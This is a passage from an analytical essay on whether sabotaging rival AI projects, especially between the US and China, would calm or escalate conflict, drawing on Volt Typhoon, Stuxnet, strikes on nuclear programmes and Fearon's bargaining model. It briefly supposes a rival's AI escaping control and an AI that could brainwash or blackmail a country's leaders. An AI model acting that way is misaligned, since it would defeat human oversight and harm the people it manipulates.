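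The argument is that the opponent escalates out of confidence, so evidence that hacks rarely make people angry does not refute it. But nobody has tested the argument, and it depends on the attacker trying to make the other side back down. If both governments want to end the crisis, a mild attack might let one of them show that it did something. Fischerkeller himself has described reversibility as an advantage outside crises.

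### Spying or preparing to attack

Hackers can also make a crisis worse without attacking anything, if the other side finds them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines this danger between the United States and China. A serious cyber attack has to be tailored to its target, so attackers usually spy on the network first. Stuxnet's makers first used other code to spy on Iranian targets, and what they learned let them manipulate the centrifuges precisely. Iranian hackers spent months inside Saudi Aramco's network before attacking it. Attacks that skip this work tend to be weak, such as the floods of traffic that Iran sent to American banks' websites in 2012.

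A serious cyberattack takes so long to prepare that starting after a crisis begins is almost certainly too late. A government that wants the option must break into the target's systems during peacetime and stay there.

A victim may struggle to tell a spy from a saboteur even after studying the intrusion. A burst of communication with the planted code might mean that an attack is coming, or only that the intruder is stealing a lot of files. The target can be a clue, since the controls of a power station are more useful to a saboteur than to a spy. But intruders can change their purpose, and some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused Ukraine's first blackout started out as spies. This also means that a government that is only spying has no convincing way to prove it.

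Buchanan and Cunningham describe four things that could happen when a state discovers such an intrusion during a crisis. They use "force" to mean destructive cyber attacks as well as kinetic ones.

| Outcome | How the victim sees the intrusion | Does it use force? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A threat serious enough to act on | Yes |
| Deliberate escalation | Tolerable, but the victim has other reasons to fight | Yes |
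| Bluster | Not a serious threat | No |
| Countervailing incentives | A serious threat, but fighting would be worse | No |

Inadvertent escalation is the only outcome in which hacking itself causes the use of force. The victim might strike because it expects to lose its military networks if it waits, or because it takes the intrusion as a sign that a conventional attack is coming. Anger could make leaders more willing to take risks, although fear could make them more cautious. An intrusion that lower-ranking specialists would recognise as routine may also alarm senior officials.

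### How Washington and Beijing see the danger

American officials have long worried about intrusions of this kind. In 1998, when tension with Iraq was high, hackers broke into the US military's logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations feared the hackers could disrupt a deployment. Several parts of the government had already begun preparing a response when investigators traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The incident shows how easily officials can fear the worst during a confrontation, though in this case they had time to find out the truth.

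President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations addressed the risk by requiring the president's approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, even if its purpose was only to collect intelligence. After President Trump loosened the rules in 2018, US Cyber Command argued that its more aggressive operations would not provoke retaliation above the threshold of armed conflict.

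Chinese military writers recognise that spying and attack are hard to separate, but Buchanan and Cunningham found little sign that they worry about the consequences. A 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science says an operator can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key. The book also says cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis or a war, and does not reconcile the two statements. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, used the same data as Western researchers to argue that states don't always assume the worst when someone hacks them. One exception is an article in a Chinese military journal by Lyu Jinghua and the American-based scholar Ariel Levite, which warned that a state might mistake intelligence gathering for preparations to attack.

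This silence could mean that Chinese officers overlooked the danger, or that they considered it and decided it was small. Buchanan and Cunningham lean towards the first explanation but had few sources, some of them old. They conclude that the evidence does not clearly show that discovering an intrusion would lead to force, but that nobody can dismiss the possibility. They also suspect that China held back in the past partly because it was militarily weaker and had good reason not to start a fight it would lose. That reason weakens as China's forces catch up.

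Cunningham's later research found more concern in Beijing, though mainly about a different danger, that the Chinese military's hacking would rebound on China. Leaders began to fear this around 2010, when they realised how exposed their own networks had become. In the ChinaTalk interview *China's Nuclear Shadow*, she describes a disorganised system in which some military hackers stole from American companies, apparently without the top leaders' approval. The leadership then imposed tighter control, which should make an unauthorised attack during a crisis less likely.

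Cunningham's 2025 book, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, is less reassuring about authorised attacks. It argues that China developed cyber weapons, conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons so that it could threaten to escalate a war without threatening to use nuclear weapons first. She calls this "strategic substitution" and stresses that no serious crisis has tested it. In 2020, Buchanan and Cunningham worried that a victim would mistake spying for preparation for an attack. But if China breaks into networks so that it can threaten to attack them, a victim that interprets an intrusion as preparation for an attack will often be right.

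### Volt Typhoon

The clearest example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. Its intrusions began in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). It broke into communications, transport, utility and government networks on the American mainland and on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with important military bases. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, exposed the group in May 2023. US agencies later concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt these services, because its choice of targets was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage" (quoted in Lawfare).

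Washington therefore believed a rival was preparing to attack American infrastructure, but did not respond with force. It disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked devices and tried to improve its own defences. CI Fortify, a protection programme that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, was partly a response to the group. These measures did not stop Volt Typhoon. It built another network after the crackdown, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

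This shows that a powerful state can discover preparations for an attack on its own territory and tolerate them for years. But the United States made the discovery public in peacetime, nine months after the Chinese military exercises that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and China has not used the access to shut anything down. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) points out that China is unlikely to do so deliberately except in a crisis or a war, and concludes that the way to prevent such an attack is to prevent the war. Erica Lonergan also wrote the earlier study of restraint, under the name Borghard.

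American officials have had years to get used to Chinese hackers such as Volt Typhoon in their infrastructure, so finding more of them in a future crisis might cause less alarm. But officials have also said publicly that these intrusions are preparation for a conflict, which would make it harder to treat a new one as ordinary spying if Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan.

An intrusion into an AI laboratory would be harder to interpret than Volt Typhoon's intrusions. Investigators concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for an attack partly because its targets included water companies, which have few secrets that a foreign spy would want. An AI laboratory is a plausible target for both espionage and sabotage, so investigators could infer almost nothing about the intruder's purpose from the choice of target.

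### The counter-example: Iran in June 2019

The best evidence that hacking can help calm a real crisis comes from June 2019, when President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran and approved a cyber operation instead. Tension had been building since May, when the United States sent an aircraft carrier group and bombers to the Middle East. On 20 June, Iran shot down an American drone. Trump said he called off the strikes because a general told him 150 people would die. Two days later, American hackers reportedly damaged a database that Iran used to track ships and disabled computers that controlled its missiles. Iran did not respond to the hacks with violence. Healey and Jervis themselves treat the episode as a clear case of pressure release.

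It is difficult to know how much the cyber operation contributed to Iran's restraint. Trump cancelled the air strikes and approved the cyber operation at almost the same time, and Iran might have stayed just as quiet if he had only cancelled the strikes. The cyber option may have affected Trump's decisions more than Iran's, by giving him a way to respond without killing anyone.

The calm was also temporary. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia. In January 2020 the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior commanders. Iran then fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, injuring more than a hundred soldiers. The hack didn't cause any of this, but it didn't settle the dispute either.

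A crisis with China would differ from the one with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons and would have lost a conventional war, so it had strong reasons not to retaliate for the hack. Trump had announced on Twitter that he had cancelled strikes, so Iran's leaders knew they had avoided a worse attack. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, the condition under which Healey and Jervis expect hacking to relieve pressure even in a crisis. Fischerkeller notes that nobody has experience of cyber operations during a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

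Hacking missile control systems would also be more dangerous in a Taiwan crisis than it was against Iran. Iran could treat the loss of its missile computers as a limited setback, but China's missile force operates both conventional and nuclear weapons. If American hackers disabled that force's control systems, Beijing might fear that Washington was trying to disarm it before a nuclear attack.

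## What happened when states sabotaged nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for sabotage of a prized AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. A government often regards its nuclear programme as essential to its security, and its enemies may regard it as a threat to their survival. Iran's case is especially useful because it shows how one government reacted when different weapons hit the same target. Over almost two decades, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's programme with malware and then with bombs, and most observers think Israel also used explosives and assassins.

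### Stuxnet

Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Stuxnet made some of the centrifuges fail while the plant's monitors showed nothing wrong. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) calls it the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across international borders.

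Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. The fullest account of their aims comes from the journalist David Sanger, who reported in The New York Times in 2012 that President Bush started the operation in 2006 and President Obama accelerated it. By his account, the United States wanted to slow Iran's programme and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz. So at least one of the attackers meant the sabotage as a substitute for force.

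The most damaging Stuxnet attacks came in 2009 and 2010. The code then spread beyond Natanz, and security researchers found it in June 2010. It infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that November that it had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. According to Chris Morton's history of the operation, Iran lost nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges and played down the damage. Playing it down made it easier for Iran's leaders not to retaliate, much as Carson's theory of secrecy would predict.

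### How much time Stuxnet gained

According to Sanger, officials in the Obama administration estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The broken machines alone can't explain a delay that long. If all 9,000 centrifuges had contributed equally, and Iran had taken a year to replace the 1,000 that broke, it would have lost a ninth of a year's output, or about six weeks. Sanger reported that only about 5,000 were spinning at the time, which would raise the loss to about ten weeks. Any further delay must have come from something else, such as engineers who no longer trusted their equipment and expanded the plant more slowly.

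The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, concluded in a report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. But the same report found no delay in the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to a Cato Institute commentary, that stock grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The commentary also quotes Lindsay's verdict that Stuxnet produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

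Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, was more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She analysed data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. The number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment both rose after the discovery of Stuxnet, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). Barzashka argued that Stuxnet might have helped Iran on balance, because it prompted Iran to protect its facilities better and led other governments to believe that the programme had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*).

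The growth of Iran's enriched uranium stock does not show that Stuxnet failed, because the stock might have grown faster without it, as Barzashka accepts. The claim that Iran benefited is harder to support, since it assumes that Iran would not have improved its security otherwise. A delay of several months fits the evidence better than two years or none. That was short for a programme that took decades, but a similar delay might matter much more in a close AI race.

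Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell, estimated in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she thought each side valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what it spent, so cost is unlikely to have influenced their decisions. Governments that placed a similar value on an AI project might also ignore the expense and difficulty that have discouraged many past operations.

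### Iran's cyber attacks on banks and Saudi Aramco

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force, but hackers linked to its government soon attacked targets abroad. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of 46 organisations, mostly banks and other financial companies, with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013. The attacks locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts and cost the victims tens of millions of dollars. In August 2012, malware erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco.

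The best evidence that the bank attacks were retaliation is an American intelligence document from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. It said that intercepted communications showed that the attacks were a response to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. The document linked the Aramco attack instead to a similar attack in April 2012, which had wiped data from computers in Iran's own oil industry and from which Iran appeared to have learned.

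"Western activities" could mean more than Stuxnet. In March 2012 the international payments network SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks, which would have made American banks an obvious target for revenge. The hackers said they were protesting a video that insulted Islam, although that may have been a cover story. The evidence supports the looser conclusion that Iran responded to a campaign of pressure on its nuclear programme partly by hacking, and chose targets easier to reach than an American nuclear plant.

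Iran seems to have reacted more violently to the killing of its scientists than to malware. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* counts ten Iranian nuclear scientists killed between 2007 and the open strikes of June 2025. In January 2012, a magnetic bomb attached to a car killed one of them in Tehran. A month later, a magnetic bomb in New Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If Israel was right, Iran retaliated in kind for both malware and car bombs, even though both had targeted the same programme. This is some of the best evidence that victims judge an attack by its means as well as its target.

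### Natanz in 2020 and 2021

In 2015 Iran agreed to keep at most 300 kg of enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In November an ambush outside Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the former head of Iran's weapons research. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021.

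On 11 April 2021 another attack cut off the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Early Israeli reports described a cyberattack, but later accounts pointed to explosives. Iran blamed Israel. Two days after the attack, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, and it started that week. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a response to Israel's "malice".

The timing strongly suggests that the sabotage influenced Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60%. But Iran might have done so later without the attack, because talks about restoring the 2015 agreement had begun in Vienna five days before the blackout, and a more dangerous programme gave Iran more to bargain with.

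The episode also shows why broken equipment is a poor measure of success, because the danger that most worried the attackers grew even though they had destroyed centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and Iran could do it with the machines it had left. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg at that level. Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reports an IAEA estimate that further enrichment could turn this into enough material for as many as ten bombs.

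### The open strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran first, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American bombers joined on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar, a response it had never made to malware.

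The ceasefire lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They combined the air strikes with cyberattacks, and Iranian internet traffic fell to as little as 1% of its normal level. Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. American leaders gave the nuclear programme as one of their reasons for the war and changing Iran's government as another.

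A memorandum signed in June 2026 stopped the fighting only briefly. By early November, talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Trump was hinting at an attack on Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. In early December he said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

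Bombing has also left the attackers less certain about what remains. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). But in November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A deputy foreign minister then barred inspectors from the damaged sites until the war ended permanently.

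The IAEA cannot say where the Isfahan plant is or what has happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium. There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since the inspections stopped. One former senior official has said Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems, but the government has announced no such decision.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

A study of earlier attacks partly explains why open attack came only in 2025, although sabotage began in about 2007. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A plan counted as serious if, for example, a leader had authorised an attack that never took place or had asked another country to help.

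Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps count 16 actual attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they class only two as peacetime strikes, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. They presumably treat American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998 as part of a conflict that continued after the Gulf War.

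The study found that a state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider it, under three conditions:

- The two countries had fought each other before.
- The country building the programme was highly autocratic.
- The two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past fighting. This confirms the calculation but can't show that past fighting causes later attacks.

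In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. The two countries fired on each other's territory in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme eight months after the second exchange. The forecast did not last, but the attack fits the pattern behind it, which is that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they have already fought.

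The United States and China meet the same conditions to some degree. China is authoritarian, the two countries' interests diverge, and their armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though a war that old may no longer matter much. On this evidence, an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than the reverse, because only China is authoritarian. But the study was about nuclear weapons, and American democracy may not make American AI less threatening to Chinese leaders.

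The study's most worrying finding is that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes cases that seem to contradict this. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. It refrained partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. The Clinton administration reached a similar decision about North Korea in 1994.

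Both findings could be true, because the statistical analysis treats attacks and serious plans together. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop leaders from planning an attack but stop them from carrying it out. The effect on carrying out attacks matters more for a confrontation between nuclear powers. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, but did not do so. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during a war, and the missiles missed.

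### Whether sabotage postponed war with Iran

The case that sabotage delayed the use of force rests mainly on Sanger's account. Israeli leaders considered bombing Iran in the years after Stuxnet but didn't do it, and negotiators reached an interim agreement in 2013. If Stuxnet helped persuade Israel to wait, a few months' delay at Natanz gave negotiators time to reach a deal that limited the programme far more than the malware had. But Israel had other reasons to wait. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out that Iran had spread its facilities across many sites and might have hidden others, so bombing might not have worked.

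Sabotage may also have made the later war more likely. Iran responded to the 2021 attack by enriching uranium to 60%, which gave Israel and the United States a stronger reason to bomb. Covert work inside Iran also helped the bombing campaign directly. At its start in June 2025, Israeli agents attacked air defences with drones they had smuggled into the country. But Israel could have built these networks of agents without using malware.

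The events of 2024 explain the war's timing better than either argument does. Sabotage had gone on for more than fifteen years without leading to open attack. Then Israel and Iran exchanged fire, and Israeli strikes weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. Most plausibly, sabotage delayed Iran's programme slightly early on, contributed to Iran's later decision to enrich further, and played a smaller part in the war than the regional fighting did.

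Stuxnet is also hard to use as a statistic, because the result depends on what counts as one case. The main dataset of cyber incidents lists it as a single incident that drew no military response. In a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay argued that it is better understood as one part of a set of campaigns over two decades. If the campaign is the unit, the same history counts as a case in which sabotage preceded a war, although the attackers, not the victim, started that war.

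### North Korea's missiles

The United States has also reportedly sabotaged a programme it had strong reasons not to bomb. In March 2017, Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Joseph Menn reported for Reuters in 2015 that an earlier attempt to sabotage the country's nuclear programme with a version of Stuxnet had failed because the Americans could not reach the machines that controlled the programme.

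Many North Korean missiles failed after Obama's order. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. But Sanger and Broad acknowledged that nobody outside the programme could tell how many of the failures sabotage had caused. New missiles often fail, and North Korea was adapting an old Soviet design with limited testing and unreliable parts.

Eight Musudan tests are too few to show whether sabotage caused the failures. If each launch had a 50% chance of failing without sabotage, at least seven of the eight would fail about 4% of the time. If that chance was 70%, the same result would happen about 26% of the time. The conclusion depends on how reliable the missile was without sabotage, which outsiders don't know.

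Any delay to North Korea's missile programme was short. In 2017 it tested missiles with a different engine, and three of them had intercontinental range. North Korea had reportedly suspected sabotage and begun an investigation, but it made no known military response. Trump threatened North Korea that year but did not attack, probably in part because it had nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul.

### Two patterns to test

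In April 1979, saboteurs in France blew up parts of Iraq's Osiraq reactor shortly before the parts were due to be shipped. In 1980, an Egyptian engineer who worked on the project was murdered in Paris. Most accounts blame Israeli agents for both attacks. France repaired the parts and sent them to Iraq, and Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981.

| Programme | Reported sabotage | Later force by the attackers | What the victim did |
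|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1979–81 | Bombing of reactor parts, killing of an engineer | Air strike in 1981 | Pursued a bomb with more determination, in secret |
| Iran, from about 2007 | Malware, explosions, killing of scientists | Air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | Enriched to higher levels, then shut out inspectors |
| North Korea, from 2014 | Cyber and electronic attacks on missile tests | None | Tested long-range missiles successfully in 2017 |

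All three victims pressed on, which suggests that sabotage may lead a government to speed up its programme. A Belfer Center policy brief warns that attacks can drive a nuclear programme underground and give the outside world a false sense of security. But governments invest heavily in programmes they value even when nobody attacks them, so progress after sabotage doesn't prove that sabotage caused it. Iran's decision of April 2021 is the strongest evidence, because it came within two days and Iran's president described it as a response. Syria is a partial counter-example, because after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, it bulldozed the remains and is not known to have built another.

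A government that discovered sabotage in its main AI project could speed up the work in ways that Iran could not. It might give the project more computing power or drop safety tests that slow development. It could also move the work to secret sites, which would make the next attack harder and leave its rival with less warning.

Attackers may turn to force when sabotage falls short. Two of the three campaigns in the table ended in air strikes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Israel took part in both and has an unusually strong tradition of attacking its enemies' nuclear programmes. The strikes did not end the programmes either. Michael Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, predicted that Iran would probably try to rebuild after a strike, perhaps in deeply buried facilities, so further covert action and bombing might be needed. The return to bombing in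 2026 and Trump's talk of striking Pickaxe Mountain fit that prediction.

The attacker stopped short of force only against North Korea, the victim best able to hit back. Fear of a destructive war is a more convincing explanation than satisfaction with the sabotage, which did not stop the missiles. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before the threat was imminent. MAIM relies on states being willing to attack when a rival is close to success, but attacks on nuclear programmes have tended to work less well at that stage.

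### Weaker victims

Iran, Iraq and North Korea were all much weaker than the states that sabotaged them. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of the strong over the weak, and that they are most attractive when deterrence is intact. Iran's weakness may explain its restraint, as it may have in June 2019. Its decision to hack banks instead of firing missiles therefore does not show that it found the sabotage tolerable.

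If the United States or China sabotaged the other's AI projects, the victim would have more ways to respond than Iran had, but both sides, as nuclear powers, would have a stronger reason to hold back. The attacker would also find it harder to do what Israel did in Iran and turn to bombing after malware failed. In that respect, a campaign against a Chinese or American AI project might look more like the one against North Korea, where sabotage failed to stop the programme and the attacker had to accept the result.

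## When fear of a rival's future power leads to force

Most explanations of why states tolerate hacking focus on the methods used. Malware rarely kills anyone, and governments have long put up with spies. But a government may also go to war over something that has not yet harmed anyone. Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants because Israeli leaders feared what Iran could do with a nuclear weapon. If leaders in Washington or Beijing come to fear a rival's AI project in the same way, the stakes may matter more to them than whether a hack kills anyone.

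### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

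Suppose one state is growing stronger relative to a rival. It could promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody could enforce the promise, and once stronger it would have reason to demand more. The declining rival has to choose between a war now, at fairly good odds, and a long peace on worse terms. If it expects to decline far enough, compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, it does better to attack.

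This can happen even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and agree about who will be stronger. The declining state doesn't have to expect an attack either, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, when it is weaker. Fearon points out that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia. In his view, the Gulf War was fought to stop Iraq from gaining so much leverage over the oil supply.

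German leaders had a similar fear about Russia's growing army in 1914. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would clearly have been unenforceable, so it was not worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. A treaty works only while other states can punish anyone who breaks it. A state whose AI gave it a decisive advantage could ignore its earlier treaties. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a sole developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage, though this is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

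A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away some of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals gain some in compensation. The leader in AI could likewise share its chips or models, but doing so would also strengthen its rival. Finland faced this difficulty in 1939, when it refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all the kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes.

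### A simple model

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. The declining state can get a share *p*₁ now but only *p*₂ later. *F* is the weight it gives to the whole future relative to the present, and *c* is the cost of war.

If it fights now, it secures its present share permanently and pays for the war, so it gets *p*₁ + *Fp*₁ − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is everything today, followed by the smaller share later, which comes to 1 + *Fp*₂. Force therefore pays if

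*F*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁ + *c*

The left side is what the state would lose by letting its rival grow stronger. The right side is what it would give up by fighting. The table uses invented numbers, with *F* = 5, *p*₁ = 0.5 and *c* = 1.

| Expected change in the declining state's share | Loss from waiting | Price of fighting | Does force pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
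| From 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| From 0.5 to 0.2, after sabotage removes a quarter of the first shift | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

If sabotage removes a fraction *s* of the expected shift, the loss from waiting in the first case falls to 2.0 × (1 − *s*). War stops being attractive once *s* reaches 0.25. This is the best argument that AI sabotage could prevent a war, since it can remove the reason for war without destroying the rival's project.

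The threshold is this low only because the model assumes the rising state would concede everything today to avoid a war. No American president would concede everything to China. If the rising state concedes nothing, the declining state keeps only its 0.5 today, so what it gives up by fighting falls to 1.0. Sabotage then has to remove half of the shift.

Delay is also less useful than permanent damage. A government with a future weight of 5 values each period at five-sixths of the one before. Postponing the whole shift by one period would remove only a sixth of the loss, too little to make war unattractive. Postponing it by two periods would remove about 31%, which is enough for now. But the government would face the same choice again when the delay ended.

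### Nuclear retaliation and the chance of failure

The model's most important omission is nuclear retaliation. In the first case, everything at stake, now and later, is worth 6. If a nuclear war meant a loss ten times that large, a 0.8% chance of causing one would be enough to remove the advantage of using force. For a state that expected to lose its entire share later, that threshold would be only 1.7%.

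This makes deliberate war between nuclear powers look very unattractive, but it assumes that a state that waits will, at worst, get nothing. Leaders who thought a rival's AI might escape control and kill everyone would value waiting at far below zero, and might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war.

The model also assumes that the shift is certain and that force would prevent it. If either is uncertain, a government has to multiply the loss from waiting by the chance that the shift is coming and by the chance that force would stop it. In the first case, force is worthwhile only if the product of the two chances is above 75%. A government that was 90% sure of the shift and 80% sure that force would work should still hold back, because the product is 72%.

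An attack on AI might well fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Some models of the race also end without conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes shared dangers in its model, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

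### Hidden programmes

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large, sudden shifts in power usually result from states' own choices, such as building new weapons. If rivals could see all such programmes, the threat of preventive war would deter states from starting them, and peace would last. But a state that can hide its work may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

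Debs and Monteiro find that preventive wars can hit states that are not building weapons. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely such mistakes become.

Satellites can find AI data centres and analysts can estimate their capacity, but it is much harder to tell what algorithms are running inside or how capable the resulting models are. Under MAIM, rivals that can't tell which project is dangerous may sabotage an ordinary one or miss the dangerous one.

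Cyber sabotage takes far fewer resources than an invasion, so a government would need less evidence to order sabotage. The same uncertainty that makes a war hard to justify could therefore make sabotage more common, including against projects that posed no threat.

### Whether AI could shift power that far

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers that differ on how much power AI could give its owner. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

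Fearon doubts that AGI would produce the kind of shift in power his 1995 theory requires. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. The enemy could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons at sea. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat.

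His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a much larger economy can't overcome a small nuclear arsenal, an AI-driven boom should not let either the United States or China conquer the other. In the model, nuclear weapons stop *p*₂ from falling very far on the issues a state cares about most.

Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed rival, and that it could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owner adapted. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he considers mass mind control fanciful.

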